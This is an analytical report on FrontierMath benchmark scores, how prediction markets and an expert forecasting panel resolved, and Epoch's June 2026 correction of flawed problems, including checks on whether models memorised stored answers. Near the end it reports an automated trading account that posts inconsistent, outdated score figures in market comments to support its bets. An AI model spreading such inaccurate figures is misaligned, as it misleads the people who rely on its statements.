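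It is less clear who tested GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says only that the company's evaluations took place in "a research environment". The score of 39.6% matches 19 correct answers out of 48, but OpenAI has only 28 of those problems. Unless the access terms had changed, Epoch must have run at least the other 20. OpenAI's table also lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 38.0%, which is impossible for one run on 48 problems, since 18 correct answers make 37.5%. OpenAI evidently copied Epoch's rounded figure and added a decimal place.

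Much of the 48% that Google DeepMind reported for its AI co-mathematician came from the scaffold. The system is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% by itself, so the cooperating agents and their extra computing added about 14 solved problems. The agents had up to 48 hours for each problem, and *AI co-mathematician* acknowledges that the system probably cost more to run than those tested before it. The record therefore doesn't show that Google had a better underlying model than OpenAI.

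From GPT-5 Pro onwards, every record was within two problems of the combined total that earlier systems had solved. Each new system solved most of those problems plus a few new ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, solved 11 of the 13 and four others. In autumn 2025, using the combined total to predict the next record would have given nine problems, which is what Gemini 3 Pro achieved. But this pattern is based on only six cases, and the combined total also depends on how many runs Epoch has made. On Tiers 1–3, where Epoch had pooled far more runs, the combined total of 57% was well above the next record.

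Models reached some correct answers by routes the problems' authors hadn't intended. Jay Pantone told Epoch AI that the solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. But when the topologist Joel Hass suggested a harder version of his problem, GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. An author whose problem remains unsolved suspects that models fail because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. Such a problem can test understanding even though only the final answer is marked.

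### The market for the end of 2025

Manifold opened a market on the best Tier 4 score of 2025 on the day Epoch announced the set. Its rules named Epoch's page as the source and pass@1 as the measure. In late October, when eleven people had traded, the market gave a 50% chance to a score of 10–20% and a 28% chance to a score of 20–30%. By mid-December those chances were 61% and 22%, according to a later copy of the market's page.

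On 48 problems, each of these ranges covers only five possible scores. A score of 10–20% means 5 to 9 correct answers, and 20–30% means 10 to 14. On the base set, a range of ten percentage points covers 29 problems.

Gemini 3 Pro's nine correct answers put it at the very top of its range, and one more would have made 20.8%. Epoch AI had marked three problems wrong because of repeated connection errors. The model solved nine of the other 45, or 20%. At that rate, its chance of solving at least one of the missing three was

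1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

If the connection failures occurred at random, there was therefore an almost even chance that they determined the range. If they were more common on problems that took a long time, the three missing problems were probably harder than average and the chance was lower.

Variation between runs also matters. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs but eight in total, so the second run added two. By the reasoning used for GPT-5's repeated runs on the base set, this implies a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 problems. With that much variation, a model that averages nine correct answers would get ten or more in over a third of its runs.

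The market's wording was also a problem, because it asked for the best performance "as of December 31st 2025" without mentioning later tests of models that already existed. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) shows that GPT-5.2 Pro was out by 11 December, but Epoch announced the model's score of 31% only in January. AI Digest's rules for 2026 allow for such tests, and a similar rule for 2025 would have put the answer in the 30–40% range.

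Two reports also suggest an earlier result for the same model. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Science and Mathematics* reports that on 31 December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the model's high Tier 4 score. An undated item in Aigazine describes a leaderboard with the model at 29.2%, or 14 correct answers. If Epoch's page showed that score before midnight, the correct range was 20–30%. However, Epoch's January announcement gave the previous record as 19%, which counts against an earlier score of 29.2%.

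The Brier scores below use the same method as those for the base-set market, and lower scores are better. A forecast that gave equal odds to all ten ranges would score 0.90.

| Best score of 2025 | Correct range | October odds | December odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 10–20% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 29.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, if published in time) | 20–30% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro, if January tests count) | 30–40% | 1.23 | 1.33 |

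The evidence favours the first row. On that reading, the traders did well, far better than those in the base-set market, whose October odds scored 1.19. But their forecast looks poor if the judge accepts a score that Epoch published a few weeks later.

### Older questions and a larger benchmark

Before Tier 4 existed, Eric Neyman asked on Manifold how the FrontierMath questions would resolve if Epoch added such a tier to the official benchmark. He thought the fair solution was to keep to the original problems, apart from small corrections, but he worried that Epoch might publish only a combined score. Eli Lifland agreed that the original set would count. He expected Epoch to publish that set's score separately and planned to estimate it from public information if it didn't. Epoch did report the two sets separately, so he did not need to make an estimate.

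Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* has a similar safeguard in its rules, which count only the "original" benchmark even if Epoch adds new tiers or problems. A trader still asked whether Tier 4 was included, and on 5 February 2026 the creator ruled that the question covered only Tiers 1–3, because the market was older than Tier 4.

This was the natural reading, though "original" is imprecise because the base set had grown since the version with 180 problems. A trader who insisted on the literal rule against added problems could have demanded a score on the older version, which Epoch's leaderboard doesn't provide. The creator avoided that argument by naming the tiers.

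Some later contracts specify the tier from the start, including Manifold's Tier 4 market for 2025 and the one that matches AI Digest's survey for 2026. Others refer only to "FrontierMath". Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* covers scores on the "standard" benchmark and excludes partial versions. That wording was clear enough when there was only one set of problems, but once Epoch AI described the full dataset as 350 problems, a trader could argue that Tiers 1–3 were themselves a partial version. The market's background section doesn't clarify which problems count, since it wrongly describes them as coming from competitions such as the IMO.

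### One model with three scores

Another Manifold market asked, "Will any AI model achieve > 40% on Frontier Math before 2026?" The title mentions no tiers, and in late October its price implied a 34% chance. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with a score for each set. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reproduces them: 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 and 14.6% on Tier 4. These correspond to 117 and seven correct answers, so the pooled score is

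(117 + 7) / (290 + 48) = 124/338 = 36.7%.

| Problems counted | Correct | Score | Correct answers needed to exceed 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 117 of 290 | 40.3% | 117 |
| Tier 4 | 7 of 48 | 14.6% | 20 |
| All tiers pooled | 124 of 338 | 36.7% | 136 |

On Tiers 1–3 the model passed by a single answer, as 116 correct answers would have made exactly 40%. On Tier 4 it had about a third of the correct answers it needed, and on the pooled set it was 12 short. OpenAI's article about science and mathematics, published the same day, gave only the 40.3% score. The article labelled it "Tier 1–3", but a judge who relied on that article alone would not have seen the scores below the threshold.

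Tier 4 makes up 48 of the 338 private problems, or 14%, so adding it to the base set (Tiers 1–3) lowers a model's score by 14% of the gap between its scores on the two sets. For GPT-5.2 the gap was almost 26 points, which lowered its score by 3.6 points. By April 2026 the gap had halved, with GPT-5.5 Pro scoring 52.4% on the base set and 39.6% on Tier 4. Its score on all the problems together was 50.6%, so it would have passed a 50% threshold on the base set and on the combined set, but not on Tier 4.

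## The June 2026 correction and the contracts it moved

In the spring of 2026, Epoch found errors in more than 40% of FrontierMath's problems, so the scores that forecasters had argued about came from a faulty test. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The same models scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher on it, and the price of at least one betting contract on those scores tripled.

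### How Epoch found the errors

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page that it was reviewing the problems with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It promised to publish new scores on a corrected set after people had thoroughly reviewed the problems.

The final count was higher than a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The error rates were similar in the base set (43%) and Tier 4 (38%), but Epoch removed seven of the 19 flawed problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the base set, presumably because research-level problems are harder to repair.

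Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, called the errors "small but critical". In January, Epoch AI had found an error of this kind in a public sample problem. The problem's wording was slightly wrong, and several models that had correctly solved it as written, with the answer 281718171540, had received no credit.

Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems the same month. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch could regrade old answers, which showed that five models had solved the problem. The other had incorrect wording, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

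Epoch had expected far fewer errors. Its estimate of about 5% came from a second review of 35 problems, in which Elliot Glazer and colleagues reported two wrong answers. The small sample can't explain the difference from 42%. If 42% of the problems had contained errors that a reviewer would notice, the chance of finding two or fewer in 35 would have been about two in a million. Unless the early problems had far fewer errors than the later ones, the reviewers must have missed errors or used a narrower definition of an error.

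The definition was probably part of the reason, because the second review also found six problems with missing assumptions. A problem missing an assumption can have a different answer from the one on file, or no definite answer. Counting those six problems as flawed would have raised the estimate to as much as 23%.

AI could not have done much to help find errors in FrontierMath in 2024. When the best model solved 2% of the problems, a disagreement between a model and the stored answer almost always meant the model was wrong. By 2026 the best models were solving most of the problems without errors, so a disagreement had become a good reason to check the stored answer.

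*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Epoch compared FrontierMath's error rate to that of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition. Even if the comparison is fair, forecasters couldn't have allowed for the errors in advance, because they had only the 5% figure. One Manifold trader had used that figure to work out how many error-free problems a model must solve to score 85%.

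### The same models on both versions

GPT-5.5 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 52.4% on version 1 to 87.7% on version 2. The gain could have come from the corrected problems, the removal of bad ones, or more generous test settings.

Removing problems made little difference. With 152 correct answers out of 285 problems instead of 290, GPT-5.5 Pro would have scored 53.3%, less than a percentage point higher. The standard settings don't explain much either, because Epoch AI publishes the same instructions and limits for version 2 as for the last release of version 1, including a maximum of a million tokens per problem.

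The settings do matter for older scores. Epoch's tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025 raised GPT-5's score by about four points. Anyone comparing a score from August 2025 with one on version 2 should therefore attribute a few points of the difference to the larger budget and the rest to the corrections.

The corrected problems are enough to explain the rise on Tiers 1–3. Epoch corrected 123 problems in these tiers. At most ten of them are public samples, which don't count towards the scores, so between 113 and 123 do count. If GPT-5.5 Pro got no credit for these problems before and now solves 87.7% of them, the same share as on the whole set, it would have gained between 99 and 108 correct answers, slightly more than the 98 it actually gained.

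The table makes the same comparison for other models, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages. The version 2 scores for GPT-5.4 Pro come from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmarks. Those for the GPT-5.5 models and Google's AI co-mathematician come from Digital Applied, and GPT-5.2's 67% comes from Epoch's page on that model.

| System and problem set | Version 1 | Version 2 | Extra correct answers | Expected from the corrections |
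|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Tiers 1–3 | 118 of 290 (40.7%) | about 191 of 285 (67%) | 73 | 76–82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | about 145 of 290 (50%) | 235 of 285 (82.5%) | 90 | 93–101 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 152 of 290 (52.4%) | 250 of 285 (87.7%) | 98 | 99–108 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) | 6 | 6–7 |
| AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 | 23 of 48 (48%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 8 | 8–9 |
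| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 12 | 7–9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 32 of 41 (78%) | 13 | 8–9 |

(No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 72.5%, so one of GPT-5.5's problems apparently went unscored.)

On Tiers 1–3, all three models gained slightly less than expected, probably because they had already received credit for a few of the flawed problems. Their version 1 scores were close to 60% of their version 2 scores, so dividing a model's version 1 score on these tiers by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of what it would have scored on version 2.

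This ratio arises because only 162 to 172 of the 290 private problems in version 1 were sound. A model that solved all of those and got no credit for the others would have scored between 56% and 59%. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% was therefore close to the highest score a model could reach by answering correctly.

On Tier 4, the corrections explain the gains of GPT-5.4 Pro and AI co-mathematician but not those of the GPT-5.5 models. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 13 correct answers, but Epoch had corrected only 12 problems, so at least one gain must have come from an unchanged problem. Some of the excess may be luck, since Tier 4 totals typically vary by one or two problems between runs. The company's version 1 test may also have used a lower effort setting.

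GPT-5.5's part in the review is another possible cause. If it flagged problems when its own answer differed from Epoch's, it would have been most likely to find errors in the problems it could solve, so the corrected problems would suit it unusually well. The base set results don't support this explanation, however, because GPT-5.5 Pro gained no more there than expected.

Epoch AI says the models rank similarly on the two versions. Digital Applied says their order did not change, but its comparison omits GPT-5.5 Pro's version 1 score on Tier 4. Including that score shows that the leader on Tier 4 changed. AI co-mathematician was four problems ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on version 1 and one behind on version 2. The change in relative performance is small, but it would reverse the result of a bet on which company led.

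The lead on Tiers 1–3 was just as narrow. Epoch's newsletter put Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, first with 87%. The separate leaderboard that Digital Applied used listed it at 87.0% (248 problems solved), behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% (250 solved). On Tier 4, Fable 5's lead was clearer, with 36 correct answers to GPT-5.5 Pro's 32.

### Evidence about memorised answers

The corrected problems also help test whether OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions the company held, because a memorised wrong answer would have earned credit on version 1. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 base-set problems. If the errors were evenly spread, about 100 of those problems were flawed.

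GPT-5.5 Pro can't have received credit for nearly that many flawed problems. It answered 250 problems correctly on version 2. At most 123 of those had been corrected, so at least 127 were unchanged. If it did equally well on the unchanged problems in version 1, at most 25 of its 152 points on that version came from flawed problems. The true number is probably below ten.

This is better evidence than the comparison with the held-out problems, which could not rule out an eight-point advantage. It shows that GPT-5.5 Pro had not memorised most of the stored answers, but not whether OpenAI used the problems in other ways, such as to choose between training methods.

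The errors may also explain why, in the earlier comparison, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 55% of the held-out Tier 4 problems but only 25% of those OpenAI could see. The held-out problems may have seemed easier because fewer of them had errors.

### What the errors did to the 2025 forecasts

AI Digest had resolved its question for 2025 at 40.7% months before the correction. Epoch lists 67% on version 2 for GPT-5.2, which is almost certainly the model that scored the 40.7%. The errors therefore lowered the best score of 2025 by about 26 points, more than the year's recorded gain from the survey's starting figure of 24%.

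Using the corrected score changes which forecasts look good:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Compared with 40.7% | Compared with 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, before o3 | about 10% | 31 points too low | 57 points too low |
| AI Digest survey, everyone | 40% | 1 point too low | 27 points too low |
| AI Digest survey, after o3 | about 50% | 9 points too high | 17 points too low |
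| Metaculus, 15 forecasters | 65.7% | 25 points too high | 1 point too low |
| Metaculus, 22 forecasters | 42.4% | 2 points too high | 25 points too low |

By this measure, Metaculus's forecast got worse as its users learned more about the scores on version 1. Manifold's cash-prize market from February 2025, which had given its highest odds, 38%, to a score between 65% and 100%, also looks much better. Its Brier score (lower is better) would improve from about 1.00 to 0.48, while the score for the October odds would worsen from 1.19 to 1.27.

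The errors had also lowered the scores on which the most optimistic forecasters based their forecasts, so the correction does not show that those forecasters were right. Dividing the survey's 24% for o3 by 0.6 gives 40%, and people who had seen 40% in December 2024 would surely have forecast more than 50% for the following year.

The proportional increase is a fairer test. The typical respondent after o3 expected the best score to roughly double, from 24% to 50%. It rose by a factor of 1.7, from 24% to 40.7%, and a rise from 40% to 67% is the same factor. These respondents were therefore a little too optimistic about progress on either version, although a score above 50% can't double. The Epoch researcher who expected the best score to "clearly exceed 50%" has a better claim to have been right about the models' ability, since he based his forecast partly on how many of the problems were within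 their reach.

The correction matters most for questions with high thresholds. Metaculus had asked 293 people whether a model would score above 85% before 2026. A perfect mathematician would have scored below 60% on version 1, not counting any credit for flawed problems. The question could resolve Yes only if Epoch corrected the benchmark in time, and few forecasters can have considered that. Until June 2026, the same limit applied to longer contracts, such as one on a score of 90% before 2027.

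The correction also changes how to read Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, which found that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems, or about 165. Between 162 and 172 problems were sound, so by then models had apparently solved nearly all the problems for which a correct answer could earn credit, though a few of the 165 may have been flawed.

In the same analysis, GPT-5 had made 100 extra attempts at each of ten unsolved problems without success. Nobody knew at the time that roughly 120 of the benchmark's problems were flawed. Most of these must have been among the 157 or so (54%) that GPT-5 had never solved, so seven or eight of the ten were probably impossible to get right. The failures were therefore much weaker evidence of the limits of GPT-5's ability than they seemed.

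### The January contract on Gemini 3

People were also betting real money on Epoch's scores at Polymarket, a prediction market where each winning share pays a dollar. One contract, on whether Google's Gemini 3 would reach 40% on Epoch's leaderboard by 31 January 2026, had a trading volume of more than $600,000.

Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.6%, or 109 correct answers out of 290. It needed seven more, for a total of 116. Epoch AI had marked ten of its answers wrong because of connection errors. At its 39% success rate on the other problems, the model had only about a 5% chance of solving at least seven of those ten.

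A complete rerun would have given Gemini 3 Pro a better chance of reaching 116. Without connection errors, its expected total was 113, and GPT-5's repeated runs suggest that totals typically vary by about four problems either way. On those figures, the chance was about one in four.

A rerun was a realistic possibility. Epoch had rerun Gemini 2.5 Pro after raising its token budget in November, and the earlier run's connection errors did not recur. Epoch also updated the benchmark twice in the last ten days before the contract's deadline. But one update was to the testing software and the other repaired the two Tier 4 problems and the public sample, so neither gave Epoch an obvious reason to rerun the base set. Traders had to predict Epoch's decisions about updates and reruns as well as judge Google's model.

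Gemini 3 scored 37.6%, so the question resolved No. Based on the usual ratio, it would probably have scored a little over 60% on version 2. Someone who bought "yes" shares because they believed the model could solve 40% of such problems was right about its ability, even though its recorded score was lower. No judge could have taken this into account in January, more than three months before Epoch announced its review.

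### The contracts for 30 June

Polymarket also had contracts on whether OpenAI and Google would reach various scores by 30 June 2026. The rules named Epoch's leaderboard and Tiers 1–3, but not a version. Eighteen days before the deadline, Epoch released version 2.

One Google contract traded near 33 cents before the release and at 99 cents just after it. Its title gave the threshold as 45%, but its web address contained the number 70. The address doesn't set the terms and may be left over from another contract in the series. Gemini 3 Pro's estimated score on version 2 was just over 60%, so the 99-cent price fits a threshold of 45% but not one of 70%.

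On version 1, a Google model would have needed 131 correct answers to reach 45%, 22 more than Gemini 3 Pro had. On version 2 it needed 129 out of 285, and Gemini 3 Pro would probably have had more than 170. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on version 1 and 87.7% on version 2, so it had already met any threshold above the first score and up to the second, but only on version 2. The Aggregate Digest listed version 2 scores for the older GPT-5.4 Pro by 18 June, so Epoch had also published results for earlier models well before the deadline.

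Traders could have anticipated much of this. Epoch AI had announced on 11 May that about a third of the problems seemed to have fatal errors and that it would publish updated scores. Dividing Gemini 3 Pro's score of 37.6% by two thirds gives 56%, comfortably above the threshold. Traders still didn't know whether Epoch would finish by 30 June or whether the new scores would count.

If the price of 33 cents dates from after that notice, it implies a lot of doubt about those questions. Suppose traders gave Google a 10% chance of passing 45% on version 1. The remaining 23 cents would then imply only about a one in four chance that, if Google failed, version 2 would both arrive in time and count. Many traders may simply not have read the notice.

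The best reason to pay on version 2 is that the rules referred the judge to Epoch's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3, and after 12 June Epoch's current leaderboard showed version 2. Epoch now labels version 1 "old". A judge who used version 1 would be adding a condition that the rules didn't contain.

Version 2 is also largely the same test, since Epoch left 172 of the 300 base problems unchanged and repaired all but five of the rest. In January, Epoch had repaired problems and adjusted published scores without renaming the benchmark. The repaired test better measures what a trader would take a contract's title to mean, because version 1 marked some correct answers wrong. Anyone who bought "no" shares after 11 May also had a public warning.

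Traders who wanted to resolve the contract on version 1 could reply that switching to version 2 defeated its purpose. When Google's best-known score was 37.6%, passing the 45% threshold required a better model. On version 2, a model Google had released the previous November was probably already well past it. The price then tripled because Epoch had corrected its answers, so the rise did not reflect Google's progress between the contract's opening and its deadline.

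They also had a precedent on Manifold, where the creator of a market on scores above 80% had ruled in February that Tier 4 didn't count because the market predated it. By the same reasoning, a contract older than version 2 should use version 1, whose scores Epoch still publishes. But version 2 repaired problems people were already betting on, whereas Tier 4 consisted of new, harder ones. Eric Neyman had allowed for "small corrections" in arguing that questions should keep to the original problems. Each of Epoch's corrections was small, though together they affected 43% of the base set.

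The rules for the Manifold market matching AI Digest's survey for 2026 wouldn't have settled the argument either. They accept an updated version of the benchmark if it is of "comparable difficulty". The mathematics in version 2 is about as hard as before, but the same model scores up to 35 points higher on the base set. A judge could reasonably use either fact to decide whether the versions are comparable.

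Paying on version 2 was the better reading of Polymarket's rules, because version 2 matched both the leaderboard and the set of problems that the rules identified. The traders had accepted those rules, though their expectations are a good argument for writing different ones. Those who bought "no" shares before 11 May have the strongest complaint, since they had no warning that Epoch might change nearly half of the test. A price of 99 cents implied about a 1% chance that the contract would fail to pay for any reason, including a dispute over the version.

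Naming a web address instead of a version would not have solved the problem. By November 2026, Epoch AI's general address for FrontierMath led to the version 2 scores for Tier 4. A judge who used it to settle a contract on Tiers 1–3 could have read GPT-5.4 Pro's score as 58.5% instead of 82.5%.

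## Forecasts for 2026 to 2030

By late October 2026, Epoch's results for version 2 showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 267 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (93.7%) and its GPT-6.1 Sol had solved all 41 in Tier 4. Most people who had made forecasts for dates between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 expected lower scores, but part of the difference comes from the June correction rather than from better models.

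The Tier 4 record was already near its maximum before GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave that model's score as 98%, or 40 of 41, and called the tier saturated. On 22 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, now top Epoch's index of general ability. They could raise the Tiers 1–3 record by at most 18 problems.

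GPT-6 Astra did better on Tier 4 than on the easier base set. This may be luck, since a model that failed Tier 4 problems at the same rate as base-set ones would have about a one in four chance of missing no more than one of the 41. Another possibility is that some errors remain in the base set, where Epoch repaired nearly all the flawed problems instead of removing them. Anyone forecasting a score of 98% or 100% on Tiers 1–3 should allow for such errors.

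GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% on version 2. Earlier models scored about 60% as much on version 1 as on version 2, so it would have scored an estimated 56% on version 1. Roughly 38 points of its score therefore come from the correction rather than from progress. The estimated score is also close to version 1's ceiling of 56% to 59%.

### The expert panel's question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a monthly survey of AI forecasts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts. According to the institute, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. The survey also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, weighted to represent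 the US population.

In the survey's first question, respondents forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The question covered only Tiers 1–3 and named Epoch as the source. Respondents were told that the best Epoch-run score in April 2025 was o4-mini's 19% and that a quarter of the problems were in Tier 3. Tier 3's share had in fact risen to about 40% in February, so the test looked easier than it was.

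Each respondent gave a median and two quartiles, which mark the ends of a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the result. The table shows the middle respondent's median in each group. Murphy and colleagues say superforecasters and experts gave similar answers.

| Date | Experts | Public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% (version 1) |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 93.7% so far (version 2) |
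| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | 93.7% so far (version 2) |

In the institute's best-known result from this question, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, meaning score at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, by the end of 2030. The 23% is the share of experts whose median forecast was 90% or more, not the probability that experts gave to saturation.

Many experts answered exactly 90%, so Murphy and colleagues got the 23% figure by averaging the share who said 90% or more and the share who said more than 90%. The upper quartile of the experts' medians was 90%, so at least a quarter of them must have said 90% or more. For the average to be 23%, no more than about a fifth can have said more than 90%.

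The experts thought saturation was more likely than a quick reading of "23%" suggests. For 2030, the median of their 75th-percentile forecasts was 93%, so at least half of the panel gave a 25% chance or more to a score of 93% or higher, which is about what GPT-6 Astra scores now. Most thought such a score was possible but not the most likely outcome, and few can have expected it as early as 2026.

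Models have met the definition on version 2 more than four years before the deadline. A score of 90% requires 257 correct answers, and GPT-6 Astra has 267. No model could have met the definition on version 1 by answering correctly.

### Which version the panel's rules select

Unlike most of the markets, the panel's question has a rule for changes to the problems. If Epoch makes any change beyond adding Tier 4, the institute will pay Epoch or a contractor to test the leading models on the April 2025 version of the benchmark. If that isn't possible, the institute will settle the question itself with advice from at least three experts in AI evaluation who aren't on the panel.

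Taken literally, the rule requires version 1. Epoch still has the old problems, so it could run the test, though a contractor would need OpenAI's permission to see them. The best score at the end of 2027 would then probably be between 55% and 60%, close to the experts' median forecast of 55%. Their forecast of 75% for 2030 would be too high, as would any forecast of saturation.

This would be a strange way to judge the experts. The rule protects them from unforeseeable changes in difficulty, but here it would require the institute to pay for a test with wrong answers in more than 40% of its problems. The three outside advisers would probably prefer version 2, but the rule calls for consulting them only if the old test is impossible to use, not if it is merely flawed.

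There may be no new scores on Tiers 1–3 to report by 2030, since Epoch has moved on to harder problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems that it announced on 1 September 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each of them in the Lean programming language within a fixed budget. If Epoch stops testing new models on Tiers 1–3, the panel's rules again leave the decision to the institute and its advisers. The new name also means that a question about "FrontierMath" could be ambiguous if it doesn't specify the set.

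### How well the panel did

Only the forecast for the end of 2025 has reached its date. Epoch AI's figure of 40.7% was ten points above the experts' median and 14 above the public's. More than three quarters of the experts had given a median forecast below that figure. The middle expert's interquartile range, 23.3% to 41.3%, just included the result, while the public's upper quartile of 35% was below it.

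Epoch's larger token budget explains part of this miss. One respondent had assumed Epoch would keep testing in much the same way. If GPT-5.2 gained about four points from the larger budget, as GPT-5 did, a little over half of the experts' error came from faster progress than they had expected. The correction can't explain any of the miss, because both the forecast and the result were for version 1.

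Some of the experts' reasons have proved accurate. One expert observed that the score had been rising by about five points every couple of months. Extending that trend from 19% in April 2025 gives about 40% at the end of the year, which is almost exactly the actual score. It gives about 61% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's version 1 score would have been about 56%. The same expert expected the pace to quicken as scores neared 50%, but it could not do so on version 1 because models were running out of sound problems to solve.

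The pessimists' arguments held up less well. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they only reproduce patterns in language. Another respondent thought AI companies weren't focused on mathematics, but a year later OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score in the first paragraph of the model's announcement. A better argument was that FrontierMath's problems were as hard as people can write, whereas many older benchmarks were designed to be just within reach of the AI of the day. This was a reason to expect FrontierMath to last longer than its predecessors, but the benchmark did not last until 2030.

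The panel's error fits a pattern that the institute has described. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH. In spring 2026 the institute repeated one of its 2025 questions for the first time, but according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that question was about AI's effect on society. The experts' answers had moved up only slightly in nine months.

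### Markets on 80%, 85% and 90%

Prediction markets had shorter deadlines. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* implied a 45% chance, and its market on a score above 85% by the same date implied 35%. In mid-May, two days after Epoch's notice about errors in the problems, Polymarket traders gave about a 23% chance to a score of 90% before 2027.

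| Score before 2027 | Price | Correct answers needed on version 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro (June) | GPT-6 Astra (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 45% | 229 | 250, passed | 267, passed |
| Above 85% | 35% | 243 | 250, passed | 267, passed |
| 90% | 23% | 257 | 250, seven short | 267, passed |

The table shows what each outcome required, although a probability can't be divided neatly between progress and correction. Without the correction, all three answers would have been No, however capable the models were. With it, the 80% and 85% thresholds could be met without further progress after April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% threshold also required a better model.

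The 23% price was therefore more reasonable than it looks. The best score on version 1 was 52.4%. A trader who had read Epoch's notice and assumed that a third of the problems were worthless could have divided that score by two thirds to get 79%. The score would still have had to rise another 11 points in seven months to reach 90%, and the trader also had to allow for a dispute over which version counted.

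It's unclear whether version 2 counts in the two Manifold markets, whose rules accept only the "original" benchmark. When Eric Neyman suggested an exception for small corrections, the markets' creator, Bayesian, answered that only the original counts and didn't mention corrections. A trader holding "no" shares could cite that answer and the old scores, which Epoch AI still publishes. But the rule was written with new tiers and problems in mind, and version 2 added nothing to Tiers 1–3.

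Bayesian opened the 80% market after hearing that about 10% of the answers were wrong, which made a score of 85% very hard to reach. The lower threshold was meant to test more closely whether AI could solve 85% of the *solvable* problems. Another trader, who knew of no audit, asked where the 10% came from. Adjusting for faulty problems made sense, but 80% was far too high. Of the 290 problems, 162 to 172 were sound, so solving 85% of those would have given a score of about 48% to 50%.

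GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% on version 1 was above that, so by the market's stated purpose, AI had succeeded by the end of April on the old version and by June on the new one. Yes is the fairer resolution of the 80% market. The case for resolving the 85% market Yes is nearly as good, although its threshold has no such history. Bayesian had said that credible results from other scaffolds would qualify, but Epoch's own scores are high enough for both markets.

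An automated account did some of the trading that kept these prices down. It bought "no" shares in both markets and explained in the comments that the best score was about 29%, which was GPT-5's result from the previous autumn. It gave the correct figure for GPT-5.2, about 40%, in one comment but went back to 29% in a later one. It also cited Epoch's October 2025 analysis as evidence that current systems hit a "fundamental wall" near 70%, but that estimate covered only the models of the time. Wrong answers in version 1 of the benchmark did limit scores, to a level below 70%.

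Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* asked about the date instead. In May 2026, the probabilities of its six options added up to 101%, so each must be the chance that AI first reaches 85% in the year before the listed date, not a cumulative probability. Traders gave 17% to 2026 (listed as "Jan 1, 2027") and 49% to 2027 ("Jan 1, 2028"), or 66% to the two years together. The market had eleven traders, and they left 4% on a deadline that had passed four months earlier, which suggests they weren't following it closely.

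This market's rules don't mention an "original" benchmark, so the case for counting version 2 is stronger here. If version 2 counts, the correct option is the one at 17%, and the market's Brier score is 0.96, worse than the 0.83 for giving the six options equal odds. A month earlier, traders in the larger market had put the chance of passing 85% before 2027 at 35%, so someone could have profited from the difference between the two markets.

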